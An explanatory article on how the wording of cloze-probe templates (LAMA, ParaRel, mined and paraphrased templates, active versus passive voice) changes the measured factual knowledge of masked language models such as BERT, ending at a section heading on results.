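# How the wording of cloze-probe templates changes what a masked language model appears to know

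## What a cloze probe is and how it is scored

A cloze probe is a test of what a language model has learned from its training text. The tester gives the model a sentence with one word missing, such as "Paris is the capital of [MASK]", and checks whether it fills the gap with "France". Researchers mostly use these probes on masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa. These models learn by filling gaps in text, so researchers can test them without further training. From 2019 on, good scores led some researchers to suggest that a language model could serve as a database of facts.

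The score depends on the wording of the sentence as well as on what the model has learned. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the television series *Homeland*. A person who knows that Showtime first broadcast it will complete "Homeland premiered on [MASK]" and "Homeland originally aired on [MASK]" in the same way, but a masked language model may name a different network in each. A tester who used only one of the sentences could then credit the model with the fact or record it as missing, depending on the verb. The example comes from ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. BERT-large gave matching answers to only about 61% of the pairs of patterns that express the same kind of fact.

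Paraphrases are sentences that express the same meaning in different words, and ParaRel also includes near matches. Rewording can switch a sentence between active voice, where the subject performs the action ("Apple developed iCloud"), and passive voice, where the subject is acted on ("iCloud was developed by Apple"). It can also add or change a quantifier, a word such as "all", "most" or "some" that indicates how many things the sentence covers.

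### How a masked language model fills a gap

Most of the experiments on template wording use BERT, a model Google released in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. The training program then picks 15% of the tokens at random. Of these, it replaces most with the marker [MASK], swaps some for random tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The model learns to predict the original token in each chosen position. The method resembles the cloze exercise, which Taylor introduced in a 1953 article and which gives the probe its name.

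At test time the same machinery runs once, with one gap:

1. The tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, with [MASK] standing where the answer should go.
2. The network computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every position, using the words on both sides of it.
3. From the vector at the masked position, the output layer computes a score s(w) for every word w in the vocabulary, which in BERT has about 30,000 entries.
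4. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), where the sum runs over all vocabulary entries v.
5. The tester sorts the words by probability and takes the top one as the model's answer.

Given "Adolphe Adam died in [MASK]", BERT-large ranks the correct answer, Paris, first with a log probability of −0.5 (roughly 60%) and London second with −3.5 (about 3%).

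Step 2 treats the words that carry the fact the same way as the words that only hold the sentence together, so changing a preposition or adding a comma can alter the vector at the gap. Training also rewards the model for predicting the word a writer used, which need not be a fact. As Elazar and colleagues point out, "tv" is a natural word to follow "originally aired on", though it would not be listed as a network in a database. The procedure also has no built-in way to abstain, so some word always ranks first.

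### From a fact to a sentence: the LAMA probe

Databases of facts usually store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). To turn triples into probes, the tester writes a template, which is a sentence pattern with one slot for the subject and another for the object, such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]". Replacing [X] with Paris and [Y] with [MASK] gives the probe "Paris is the capital of [MASK]". The same template works for every other capital in the dataset. The gold answer is the object that the dataset counts as correct, here France.

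Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced the best-known collection of such probes, LAMA ("LAnguage Model Analysis"), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They say a model knows a fact if it can predict the masked object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. LAMA takes its facts from four sources.

| Source | Facts | Relations | Where the sentence comes from | BERT-large, share correct |
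|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (facts about people, taken by hand from Wikipedia) | 5,527 | 3 | one hand-written template per relation | 10.5% |
| T-REx (facts from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia) | 34,039 | 41 | one hand-written template per relation | 32.3% |
| ConceptNet (everyday knowledge, such as what birds have) | 11,458 | 16 | an existing sentence with the object masked | 19.2% |
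| SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions) | 305 | – | each question rewritten by hand as a statement | 17.4% |

Later work concentrated on T-REx, and BERT-large's 32.3% became the headline result. By comparison, always guessing the most frequent object for the relation, whatever the subject, would score 22.0%, because some answers are much more common than others. For example, *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) found that Antarctica is the gold answer 72% of the time in the T-REx relation that links places to continents. BERT-large did much better on some kinds of relation than on others, scoring 74.5% on the two relations that pair each subject with its own object, such as capitals, but 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several objects, such as shared borders.

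The 32.3% is an average over the 41 relations, each with equal weight, so it can barely change even when wording has a large effect on one relation. A new template for a single relation can move the average by at most 2.4 points, even if it takes that relation from no correct answers to all correct.

LAMA also restricts answers to a single token. Petroni and colleagues did this because producing longer answers requires extra settings, such as how heavily to penalise length, which would have made the measurement less clear. But models split words differently. For example, the lowercase version of BERT keeps "togo" whole, while the case-sensitive version splits "Togo" in two. When Wiland and colleagues checked the names of 194 UN member states, the single-token rule excluded 32% of them for case-sensitive BERT and 88% for RoBERTa. To compare models, the LAMA experiments had to rank words within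 a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. The best-known probe therefore covers facts with common, short answers, and results on template wording from LAMA apply to those facts.

### P@1, top-k accuracy and candidate sets

The usual score is precision at one (P@1), the share of probes on which the model's top-ranked word is a gold answer. A gold answer ranked second earns no credit. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in [MASK]", BERT-large gave Rome and Florence the same log probability to one decimal place, −1.8, but ranked Rome marginally higher. The gold answer is Florence, so the probe scores zero.

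Top-k accuracy, written P@k in the LAMA paper, is more forgiving. It counts a probe as correct if the gold answer is among the k highest-ranked words. On T-REx, BERT ranked the gold answer in its top ten for around 60% of the facts and in its top hundred for about 80%. The gap between first place and the next few places persists in newer models. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B, a text-generating model from Meta, ranked the right answer first for 17.2% of a set of encyclopedia facts and in the top five for 57.9%. When the right word already ranks second or third, a change in wording that shifts the probabilities slightly can be enough to turn a failure into a success.

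Scoring against a single gold answer can mark a true answer wrong. In *KAMEL*, Kalo and Fichtel (2022) give the example "Barack Obama can speak [MASK]", where a model that answers "Indonesian" loses the point if the gold answer is "English", although Wikidata lists both languages. The original LAMA paper describes a filter that removes other listed objects from the ranking before scoring, but not everyone who reused the data applied it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), for example, scored against one answer per fact in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*. Two templates for a relation with several true objects may then get different scores even though both produce true answers.

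Many later studies choose the model's answer from a candidate set, a list of permitted words. *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) builds the list for each relation from all the objects that occur with it in the dataset. The model still computes probabilities over its full vocabulary, but the tester considers only the words on the list and takes the most probable one.

In the LAMA probe "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in [MASK]", the gold answer is "Philippines". BERT-large ranked "Manila" first, with a log probability of −3.2, and "Philippines" second, with −3.6. The months "February" and "December" followed closely, and "Argentina" was fifth.

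Under P@1 with the open vocabulary, this is a failure. If the candidate set contains only countries, Manila and the two months drop out, "Philippines" ranks first, and the same model output counts as a success. The words "created in" can introduce a city, a country or a month, and the candidate set specifies which of these the tester wanted.

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, describe this as a split between two tasks. Typing means finding the right kind of word (a country), and ranking means finding the right word of that kind (the Philippines). A candidate set supplies the type, so the model only has to rank, and the result depends less on the template. Without a candidate set, an ambiguous template can ruin the score for a whole relation. Kassner and colleagues observed that the English BERT completes "[X] was born in [MASK]" with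 cities, while multilingual BERT completes it with years. To fix such failures, they had native speakers correct and then paraphrase the German templates, but the open-vocabulary score rose only from 18.1% to 20.9%.

Scores with candidate sets are higher and not directly comparable with LAMA's 32.3%. Elazar and colleagues report 48.1% for BERT-large using LAMA's own templates, but they had also removed some facts and relations, so the candidate set accounts for only part of the rise. A higher score also does not necessarily mean the model knows more. Dufter and colleagues tested fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, by picking the candidate whose vector lay closest to the subject's. This procedure does not use the relation at all, yet it scored 41.2% on the T-REx facts, against 39.6% for the smaller version of BERT with the same candidates. When the candidate list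 already fixes the type of answer, a general association between two names is often enough to pick the right one.

Adding wrong options to the list also lowers accuracy, as Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) found in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*. Their study follows the current practice of scoring whole sentences. The tester fills the gap with each candidate in turn, adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens, and picks the sentence with the highest total. With a masked language model, the tester gets these probabilities by masking the tokens one at a time. This method allows answers of any length and makes it possible to compare masked models with models that write from left to right. On a dataset of 7,731 facts with balanced answers, averaged over five templates per relation, BERT-large scored 19.3% and ModernBERT-large, a more recent masked model, scored 22.0%. Llama-3.1-8B,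 which writes from left to right and is more than twenty times as large, scored 62.2%.

### What a wrong answer means, and what a right one means

A wrong answer may mean either that the model lacks the fact or that it has the fact but the template failed to bring it out. A single probe is not enough to determine which.

Jiang and colleagues give a clear case of the second kind. Microsoft developed DirectX, a piece of graphics software. With LAMA's hand-written template, "DirectX is developed by [MASK]", BERT's first choice was Intel, with a log-probability of −1.06, ahead of Microsoft at −2.21. With "DirectX is created by [MASK]", Microsoft came first at −2.23, just ahead of Intel at −2.30. Microsoft also came first with "[MASK] released the DirectX", a pattern taken from Wikipedia text. Changing "developed" to "created" left Microsoft's probability at about 11% but lowered Intel's from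 about 35% to 10%. A template can therefore produce the right answer by making a wrong one less likely, without making the right one more likely.

Petroni and colleagues knew that some of their templates were better than others, so they argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains. They defended using a single template per relation by comparing it to querying a database, which returns nothing if the user asks for "is-working-for" when the relation's name is "works-for". This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a database's users can look up the relation's exact name, whereas nobody knows in advance which English phrase will work best on BERT.

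Trying more templates helps to show whether a model lacks a fact or only failed to retrieve it. If the model fails with one template but succeeds with another, this suggests that the first failure was one of retrieval. Failure with every template doesn't prove that the fact is absent, because an untried wording might have worked. For about a third of the facts in ParaRel, no template in the set drew the correct answer from BERT-large, and it is reasonable to think that many of those facts are absent from the model.

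In the largest recent models, errors now come much more from failed retrieval than from missing knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts in its test, yet failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared what three language models express with what a scoring method could read from their internal states, and the scoring method found more knowledge in all three, by a relative average of 40%. Both results show that a wrong answer can be poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, but they don't show how BERT's errors divide between the two causes, because these models are far larger and the tests were not masked-word probes.

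Another weakness of the lower-bound argument is that it treats every correct answer as knowledge. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* because a template may suggest a common answer whatever the subject. If that answer is frequent in the dataset, the model scores points for facts it never learned. P@1 can therefore be too low when a template fails to retrieve a fact and too high when it suggests the answer. A higher score after rewording does not by itself show whether the new template retrieves more facts or suggests more of the answers.

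## The words that name the relation

The simplest rewording changes only the relation phrase, the words that link the subject to the object, as when "[X] was born in [Y]" becomes "[X] is native to [Y]". The subject, the gap and their order stay the same, but the model's score can change for three reasons.

One phrase for a relation may have appeared more often than another in the model's training text. LAMA's template for Wikidata's "subclass of" relation was "[X] is a subclass of [Y]", which few people would write. When Jiang and colleagues changed it to "[X] is a type of [Y]", which means almost the same, accuracy on the relation rose by 22.7 percentage points.

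The phrases may also differ slightly in meaning. Someone born in Vienna while their parents were passing through may not be native to the city in the usual sense. The two templates then test for different facts, and a model's differing answers could both be correct.

Finally, the phrases may call for different types of answer. "Was born in" can introduce a year or a place, but "is native to" can introduce only a place. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, give the example of the footballer Manuel Neuer, who can truthfully be said to play for either Bayern Munich or Germany.

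If two templates have the same meaning and call for the same type of answer, a gap between their scores shows that the model's recall depends on the phrase. If the meanings differ, the model may know one fact and not the other. If the types of answer differ, the gap may come from the scoring, because one template leads to true answers that the dataset doesn't count.

### Using examples to remove ambiguity

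Adding examples to a probe can specify the type of answer without changing the relation phrase. Adolphs and colleagues put completed examples of the same relation before the probe, as in "Ronaldo plays for Portugal. Neuer plays for [MASK]." If the examples raise the score, ambiguity was probably part of the problem.

Rodmarton is a village in England. Given "Rodmarton is a [MASK]", BERT-large ranked "farmer" first (3.9%) and "businessman" second (2.5%). When a sentence about an airport came before the prompt, its top two predictions were "town" (16.9%) and "village" (14.7%). When "Nantmor is a village" came before it instead, "village" rose to 75.5%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the model could have copied the word from the example.

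On the T-REx facts, adding ten examples with similar subjects raised BERT-large's P@1 from 32.5% to 44.8%. The relations that gained most were mainly ambiguous ones, such as "located in" and "is a", while "capital of" and "developed by" were among those that gained least. On the two relations that pair each subject with its own object, the score fell from 74.5% to 68.7%. Examples therefore seem to help mainly where the template leaves the type of answer open. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for the DirectX case, where replacing "developed" with "created" changed BERT's top prediction from Intel to Microsoft, because BERT predicted mostly company names with both wordings.

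### Finding templates by mining and paraphrasing

Jiang and colleagues generated new templates in two ways to find out how much of BERT's poor score on LAMA came from the hand-written ones.

The mining method starts from known facts and collects Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a fact, on the assumption that such sentences usually state the relation. It turns the words between the two names into a template, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "[X] was born in [Y]". This doesn't work for "The capital of France is Paris", because the important word, "capital", comes before both names. For such sentences, a parser (a program that identifies the grammatical links between words) finds the shortest chain of links from subject to object. The template runs from the leftmost word of the chain to the rightmost, which gives "capital of [X] is [Y]".

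Mining produces varied phrases, but some are useless. For example, the pattern "[X], [Y]" is frequent in Wikipedia but names no relation.

The paraphrasing method stays closer to the original wording. A translation program turned a starting template into seven German versions, then translated each back into English in seven ways. The researchers ranked the results by the probability of the full round-trip translation and kept the best. This method can turn "[X] shares a border with [Y]" into "[X] has a common border with [Y]" or "[X] adjoins [Y]".

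With up to 40 generated templates per relation, the researchers needed a way to choose. They measured each template's accuracy on a separate set of Wikidata facts, about 950 per relation, with no overlap with the test facts. They then either used the most accurate template alone or combined several. The simple combination averages the log probabilities from the K best templates:

s(y) = (1/K) Σ log pᵢ(y)

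Here pᵢ(y) is the probability of word y under template i, and the word with the highest s is the answer. Averaging logs rather than plain probabilities penalises any word that even one template makes very unlikely. The optimised combination gives each template its own weight in place of 1/K. The weights add up to 1 and are trained to make the gold answers in the separate facts as probable as possible.

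| Accuracy on T-REx, best result of each kind | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's hand-written templates | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| One selected template per relation | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Optimised combination | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Any-template accuracy | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Any-template accuracy is the share of facts that the model answers correctly under at least one template. It is the score the model would get with the best template for each fact, but nobody could choose those templates without already knowing the answers. It also overstates what the model knows, since every extra template is another chance to produce the correct answer by luck.

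The optimised combination raised accuracy by 8.5 points on BERT-base and 11.6 on BERT-large. Some of this gain comes from answers common in the dataset. Jiang and colleagues also computed accuracy for each distinct object and averaged the results, so that French counts once among native languages even though it is the answer for more than half the people. On this measure, accuracy rose by only 3.8 points on BERT-base (22.8% to 26.6%) and 5.0 on BERT-large (25.7% to 30.7%).

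The learned weights also show that a template can be useful without paraphrasing the relation. For the relation between a subject and its religion, "[X] who converted to [Y]" received the highest weight, 0.615, and "[Y] tirthankara [X]" received the next highest, 0.190. A tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism, so the second template makes sense only for that religion.

The weights carried over well between the two sizes of BERT. BERT-base scored slightly higher with weights learned on BERT-large (40.1%) than with its own, and BERT-large lost 1.7 points with weights from BERT-base. The better templates were therefore not specific to one model, although the two models share a design and training text.

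### Which changes of phrase mattered

The table lists six cases in which a mined template beat LAMA's own by a wide margin. Jiang and colleagues reported the gains but did not test the causes separately, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Relation | Mined template | LAMA's template | Gain in points | What probably changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | [X] who converted to [Y] | [X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion | 60.0 | form of the answer, and meaning |
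| Subclass of | [X] is a type of [Y] | [X] is a subclass of [Y] | 22.7 | familiarity |
| Record label | [X] recorded for [Y] | [X] is represented by music label [Y] | 17.2 | familiarity |
| Position held | [X] is elected [Y] | [X] has the position of [Y] | 7.9 | meaning, now limited to elected posts |
| Headquarters | [X] is based in [Y] | The headquarter of [X] is in [Y] | 4.9 | familiarity |
| Place of death | [X] died at his home in [Y] | [X] died in [Y] | 4.6 | type of answer (a year no longer fits), and meaning |

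Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain on religion to simpler syntax. Adolphs and colleagues found a better explanation in the gold answers. These are nouns, such as "Christianity" and "Islam", but LAMA's template needs an adjective, as in "the Christian religion". A model that answered "Christian" was right but still scored zero. Most of the 60-point gain may therefore reflect this mismatch rather than what BERT had learned about religion.

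The example also shows that a template can score better while describing the relation less accurately. Many people belong to a religion without having converted, and many people die away from home. Selecting templates by the model's accuracy alone favors such phrases whenever they lead to the listed answer.

These gains are unusually large. On BERT-base, choosing the best mined template for each relation raised the average over all 41 relations by only 0.3 points, from 31.1% to 31.4%, so the mined templates must have helped on some relations and hurt on others.

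### Changing a single word

Some paraphrases differed from each other by one word, which makes the cause easier to isolate. Jiang and colleagues list five such edits:

- Changing "[X] plays **in** [Y] position" to "[X] plays **at** [Y] position" raised accuracy by 23.2 points.
- Changing "[X] was **created** in [Y]" to "[X] was **made** in [Y]" raised it by 10.8 points on the relation that links a work or product to its country of origin.
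- Changing "[X] **was** created in [Y]" to "[X] **is** created in [Y]" raised it by 10.0 points on the same relation.
- Inserting or deleting one word in the templates "[X] is a part of [Y]" and "[X] plays in [Y] position" brought 2.7 and 2.2 points.

The first edit is the most telling. "In" and "at" mean the same thing here, and both templates ask for a playing position, so the 23-point difference isn't explained by a change in the fact or the type of answer requested. "Made in" and "created in" can suggest different types of answer, because "made in" commonly comes before a country's name, while "created in" often comes before a year.

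The researchers chose these cases because the effects were large. Across all pairs of templates, the number of edits needed to turn one template into the other had a correlation of 0.25 with the share of facts that the model got right with only one of the two. Pairs with more different wording therefore tend to disagree slightly more, but the number of edits is a poor predictor of how much the results will change.

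Wording had a smaller effect when the model had more information. In *TOKEN is a MASK*, Davody, Adelani and colleagues (2022) used templates to sort names in news text into people, places and organisations. They gave BERT the original sentence followed by a probe such as "Munich is a [MASK]", then compared the probabilities of listed words such as "city", "man" and "company". The F1 score, which combines the share of labels that are right with the share of names found, was 60% with "is a" and 57% with "was a". The scores for each type of name changed more, falling from 69% to 60% for places and from 80% to 72% for people, but rising from 42% to 48% for organisations. On a second dataset, the overall scores were 57% and 55%.

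Longer verb phrases also made little difference on the news text, where "is an example of a" scored 59% and "denotes a" scored 55%. Davody and colleagues conclude that natural-sounding templates perform much alike. The word lists probably contribute to this stability because, like a candidate set, they supply the type of answer. But one grammatical template, "There are many [MASK]s but [TOKEN] stands out nevertheless", with the name in place of [TOKEN], scored only 36% overall and 15% on people.

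### Hypernymy: "is a", "such as" and "my favorite"

A hypernym is a word for a broader category, as "bird" is for "robin". Hypernymy is a good test of how phrasing affects a model's answers because English has many ways to express the relation and the facts are common knowledge.

Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, tested BERT-base on 863 nouns from 25 categories. The nouns came from a 1969 collection of category members, so almost every English speaker would know them. The right-hand column gives the score when BERT is not allowed to repeat the noun from the question, which rules out answers like "a robin is a robin".

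| Template | P@1 | P@1 without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| A [X] is a type of [MASK] | 16.2% | 31.4% |
| A [X] is a [MASK] | 30.3% | 38.7% |
| My favorite [MASK] is a [X] | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| a [MASK], such as a [X] | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| A [X] is a [MASK]. So is a [second noun]. | 51.7% | 57.4% |

The best template with one noun was "a [MASK], such as a [X]", which scored 48.3%. It is one of the patterns that Marti Hearst proposed in 1992 for finding category names in ordinary text. Adding a second noun from the same category raised the score further, because it rules out other meanings of the first. For example, "orange" could be a fruit or a colour, but putting "purple" next to it suggests the colour.

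"Is a type of" states the relation most explicitly and did worst. Hanna and Mareček suggest that it is rarer in the training text than plain "is a". Repetition accounts for part of the deficit, since the gap between the two templates shrinks from 14 points to 7 once BERT may not repeat the noun. (The article before the gap also affects these scores, since "a" rules out "animal".)

The ranking of the templates also depends on the gold answers. BERT answered "felony" for "embezzlement", and the scoring program marked this wrong because the dataset lists a different hypernym. When Hanna and Mareček checked 100 of the supposedly wrong answers to the "such as" template by hand, 35 were correct, which implies a true accuracy of about 66%. The same check put "my favorite" at about 76%, roughly 10 points ahead of "such as", although automatic scoring had put it 12.6 points behind.

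Neither figure proves that BERT understands categories. On a harder set of 1,500 words, BERT completed the "my favorite" template with "word" for 305 of them, which is true of any word, whatever it means. With the "such as" template, it often answered "few", as in "a few, such as Minneapolis". The "is a type of" template scored worse on the first dataset but was less prone to stock answers. Its most common first answer appeared for only 37 of the 1,500 words.

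Later work found that no pattern does best on every dataset. Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2023), in *Seeking Clozure*, tested BERT-large on six datasets with two groups of templates. One group contained definitions ("is a", "is a type of", "is a kind of"), and the other contained patterns like "such as", "including" and "and other". A test counted as a success if a correct hypernym was among the model's top ten predictions. On a dataset of common, mostly concrete nouns, the "such as" group scored 53.9% and the definitions 42.4%. On a dataset with many abstract and ambiguous nouns, the "such as" group scored 39.5% and the definitions 46.7%. On most of the other datasets, the two groups' scores were close.

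BERT's scores fell sharply when measured by all-template accuracy, the share of facts that the model gets right under every template in a group. On one dataset, Liu and colleagues got 66.8% by averaging the predictions from the three definitions, but the all-template accuracy was 42.5%. For the six "such as" patterns, the figures were 66.1% and 32.8%. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that these patterns are less reliable, because six templates give the model twice as many chances to fail as three.

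Adding a related noun to each template also helped here. A kea is a New Zealand parrot. BERT completed both "A kea is a [MASK]" and "[MASK] such as keas" with "fish", but for "[MASK] such as keas and parrots" it predicted "birds". All-template accuracy rose on all six datasets for both groups of templates.

Single examples can exaggerate the effect of a phrase. Gao and Langlais (2023), in *RaTE*, used BERT to check category trees built from restaurant reviews, and they list its answers for "shrimp" under eleven patterns. The intended answer, "seafood", ranked fifth with "shrimp is a type of [MASK]" but 146th with "shrimp is a kind of [MASK]", where the top answer was "joke". Hanna and Mareček found no significant difference when they replaced "type" with "kind", "category" or "sort" across their 863 nouns. Their result is much better evidence for choosing a template because it covers hundreds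 of nouns rather than one.

The choice of wording also matters in applications. In *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models*, Jain and Espinosa Anke (2022) built category trees by prompting language models without further training, and found that the trees' quality depended on linguistic and statistical properties of the prompts.

### People and models on the same probes

If a model answers two templates differently, the model may be unreliable, or the templates may not mean the same thing. Giving the same probes to people can help distinguish these cases. In a 2024 experiment, 48 English-speaking participants and six language models completed 10,507 probes. The 40 templates covered six relations: hypernymy, its reverse (from "bird" to "robin"), part to whole, whole to part, opposites and synonyms. The experimenters reused Hanna and Mareček's templates for hypernymy and wrote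 the others by hand. Four of the models were masked (two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa), and two were left-to-right Llama 3 models.

Any of several correct answers counted, so "orange" could be a fruit or a colour. The participants' most common answer was correct for 90% of the probes about opposites and for 66% on average across the other relations. The best model scored 57% on opposites, and the best scores on the other relations were mostly around 30%.

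Part of this gap comes from averaging over templates. The smaller Llama model's 57% on opposites is its mean over nine templates. With its best one, "the word [X] has an opposite meaning of the word [Y]", it reached 86%, close to the human score of 90%. Choosing the best template after seeing the results favours the model, but the comparison shows that the model could produce most of the opposites and that many templates failed to elicit them. The best template also varied between models. For hypernymy, RoBERTa-large did best with "is a type of" (47%), the phrase that did worst for BERT-base in Hanna and Mareček's test, while the larger Llama model did best with "is a kind of" (46%).

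Newer models remain sensitive to wording in other kinds of tests. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the wrong options in a multiple-choice science test lowered accuracy by 12% to 13% for models with one to eight billion parameters. Frontier models showed the same sensitivity.

The 2024 experiment also used Levene's test to check whether the spread of scores differed between templates. For hypernymy, its reverse and part-to-whole probes, the test found a difference in the spread of scores for the correctness of first answers in all six models. For the other three relations, it found a difference in four of the six. There was not sufficient evidence of a difference in the spread of people's scores for any relation or measure.

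This result shows that many of the templates were not interchangeable for the models. Each first answer scores 1 or 0, so if a share p of the answers is correct, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p). Two templates with different variances must therefore have different accuracies.

The human result is harder to interpret, because failing to find a difference does not show that the templates are equivalent. The test is also less sensitive in the range where people mostly scored. A rise in accuracy from 10% to 20% increases the variance from 0.09 to 0.16, which is easy to detect, but a rise from 55% to 65% changes it only from about 0.25 to 0.23. Low-scoring models could therefore show unequal variance where people would not, even if their accuracy differed by the same amount between templates. This is less of a concern for opposites, where people scored 90% and the test still found no difference.

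Even equal spread would not prove that two templates mean the same thing. Accuracies of 30% and 70% give the same variance, and two templates can have the same accuracy but draw different answers. For example, the whole-to-part templates included both "[X] has [Y]" and "[X] consists of [Y]", but if [X] is a house, "an owner" fits only the first. A stronger test would check whether people give the same answers to both templates, and would set in advance the largest difference that still counts as equivalent.

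## Active and passive voice, word order and tense

Changing a probe's voice rearranges the sentence, whereas changing "developed" to "created" replaces only one word. "iCloud was developed by [MASK]" and "[MASK] developed iCloud" state the same fact and have the same gold answer, Apple. The gap comes last in the passive version, after "by", and first in the active version, as the subject of the verb. The passive version also adds "was" and "by".

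Active and passive templates allow different words in the gap. The active version allows pronouns such as "He" and "They", which would be ungrammatical after "by". In the passive version, "by" can introduce a deadline as well as a developer, as in "completed by Friday". A gap in subject position may also favour words for people. *Deep Subjecthood* (2021) found that multilingual BERT's representation of subjects reflects meaning as well as grammar, including whether the noun names something alive. Restricting the candidates to company names removes most of these competitors, so voice may matter more when the model can answer with any word in its vocabulary.

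### Why both voices could give the same answer

A model that writes from left to right predicts each word from the words before it, so it has no context for the gap at the start of "[MASK] developed iCloud". A masked language model uses the words on both sides of the gap, so it can use "developed" and "iCloud" whether the template is active or passive. It can also be trained to predict either name in a fact, because if the training text contains "Apple developed iCloud", random masking can hide "Apple" or "iCloud".

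Experiments on the "reversal curse" suggest that this kind of training helps. The reversal curse is the failure of left-to-right models to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one they learned. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained BERT-large and Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". The models saw some facts in both orders and others in only one, and were then tested on the order they had not seen. BERT-large correctly answered 86.4% of the tests on invented celebrities and 60.2% of those comparing nonsense words. Gemma scored close to zero with ordinary next-word training. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) also found that BERT did well in both directions, although it used different measures for BERT and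 GPT models.

When Coda-Forno and colleagues changed BERT's training so that it never hid the name needed for the reversed sentence, the model got no practice at predicting that name and its accuracy fell to 0%. In the trained models, they also found that the vector for a fact was no closer to the vector for its reverse than to those for unrelated facts. Some distance is expected because the two vectors lead to different answers (the film and its director), but they should still be closer than the vectors for unrelated facts if the model kept a single record of the fact. The researchers conclude that the model probably stores each direction separately. If so, BERT could recall a fact well in the voice that its training text used and poorly in the other.

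A model can give matching answers to the active and passive templates without understanding both voices. Both templates contain "developed" and "iCloud", so a model that ignored word order would answer them the same way, but it would also give that answer to "iCloud developed [MASK]", which reverses the roles. Two studies suggest that this could happen. On artificial data, *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022) found that a masked model without position information did about as well as one with it, as long as each sentence had only one hidden word. In *What BERT is not* (2019), BERT-base had to predict a verb from its subject and object, and it relied mainly on one of the two nouns rather than on who did what to whom.

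### The ParaRel templates

Much of the evidence on how masked models handle such changes comes from ParaRel. To build it, Elazar and colleagues started with LAMA's template for each of 38 relations and added the correct paraphrases from Jiang and colleagues' templates. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, turned some of these into templates by hand, and wrote more templates themselves. Two other experts corrected the collection and discarded any template they could not agree on. ParaRel has 328 templates, with 2 to 20 for each relation and an average of 8.6.

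To check the result, the researchers filled the templates with real subjects and objects and asked graduate students in language processing whether pairs of sentences were paraphrases. The students agreed with the researchers on 95.5% of 156 intended paraphrases and 98.3% of 61 control pairs, which expressed different relations.

This is good evidence that most of the templates are close in meaning, but the check was fairly lenient. Each pair got only one answer, and students could revise an answer that differed from the researchers' label. They also compared new templates only with LAMA's original, so they could have missed small differences between two new templates. The accepted paraphrases include "[X] is native to [Y]" for "[X] was born in [Y]", although the two differ in meaning. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) introduced a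 revised version of the collection.

Elazar and colleagues also classified 100 of the pairs by type of change. The table gives the six types most relevant here. A pair could count under more than one type.

| Change | Example | Pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | [X] died in [Y] → [X] expired at [Y] | 41 |
| Small grammatical words | [X] is [Y] citizen → [X], who is a citizen of [Y] | 16 |
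| Tense | [X] is developed by [Y] → [X] was developed by [Y] | 10 |
| Subject and object swapped | [X] maintains diplomatic relations with [Y] → [Y] maintains diplomatic relations with [X] | 10 |
| Phrase moved to the front | [X] plays in [Y] position → playing as a [Y], [X] | 8 |
| Voice | [X] is owned by [Y] → [Y] owns [X] | 7 |

Only 7 of the 100 pairs changed the voice, so ParaRel's overall results reflect other kinds of rewording far more than voice.

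### How to calculate consistency

Consistency is the share of template pairs on which the model gives the same answer for the same subject. A relation with n templates has n(n − 1)/2 pairs for each fact. The tester counts the pairs that agree across all facts and divides by the total number of pairs.

Suppose that a relation has four templates and two facts, and that a model gives these invented answers:

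| Template | iCloud (gold answer: Apple) | Yahoo! Messenger (gold answer: Yahoo) |
|---|---|---|
| [X] was developed by [MASK] | Apple | Microsoft |
| [MASK] developed [X] | Apple | Microsoft |
| [X] was created by [MASK] | Google | Microsoft |
| [MASK] created [X] | Apple | Microsoft |

Four templates make 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs per fact. For iCloud, the three "Apple" answers make three matching pairs. For Yahoo! Messenger, all six pairs match, although every answer is wrong. Consistency is therefore 9 out of 12, or 75%. Any-template accuracy is 50%, because at least one template gives the right answer for iCloud. All-template accuracy is 0%, because neither fact is right under all four.

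A few unusual templates can lower consistency a lot. If seven of eight templates give the same answer, 21 of the 28 pairs match, or 75%. If the templates split six to two, 57% match. A score of around 60% can therefore occur even when most templates agree on most facts.

### Results for BERT and other masked models

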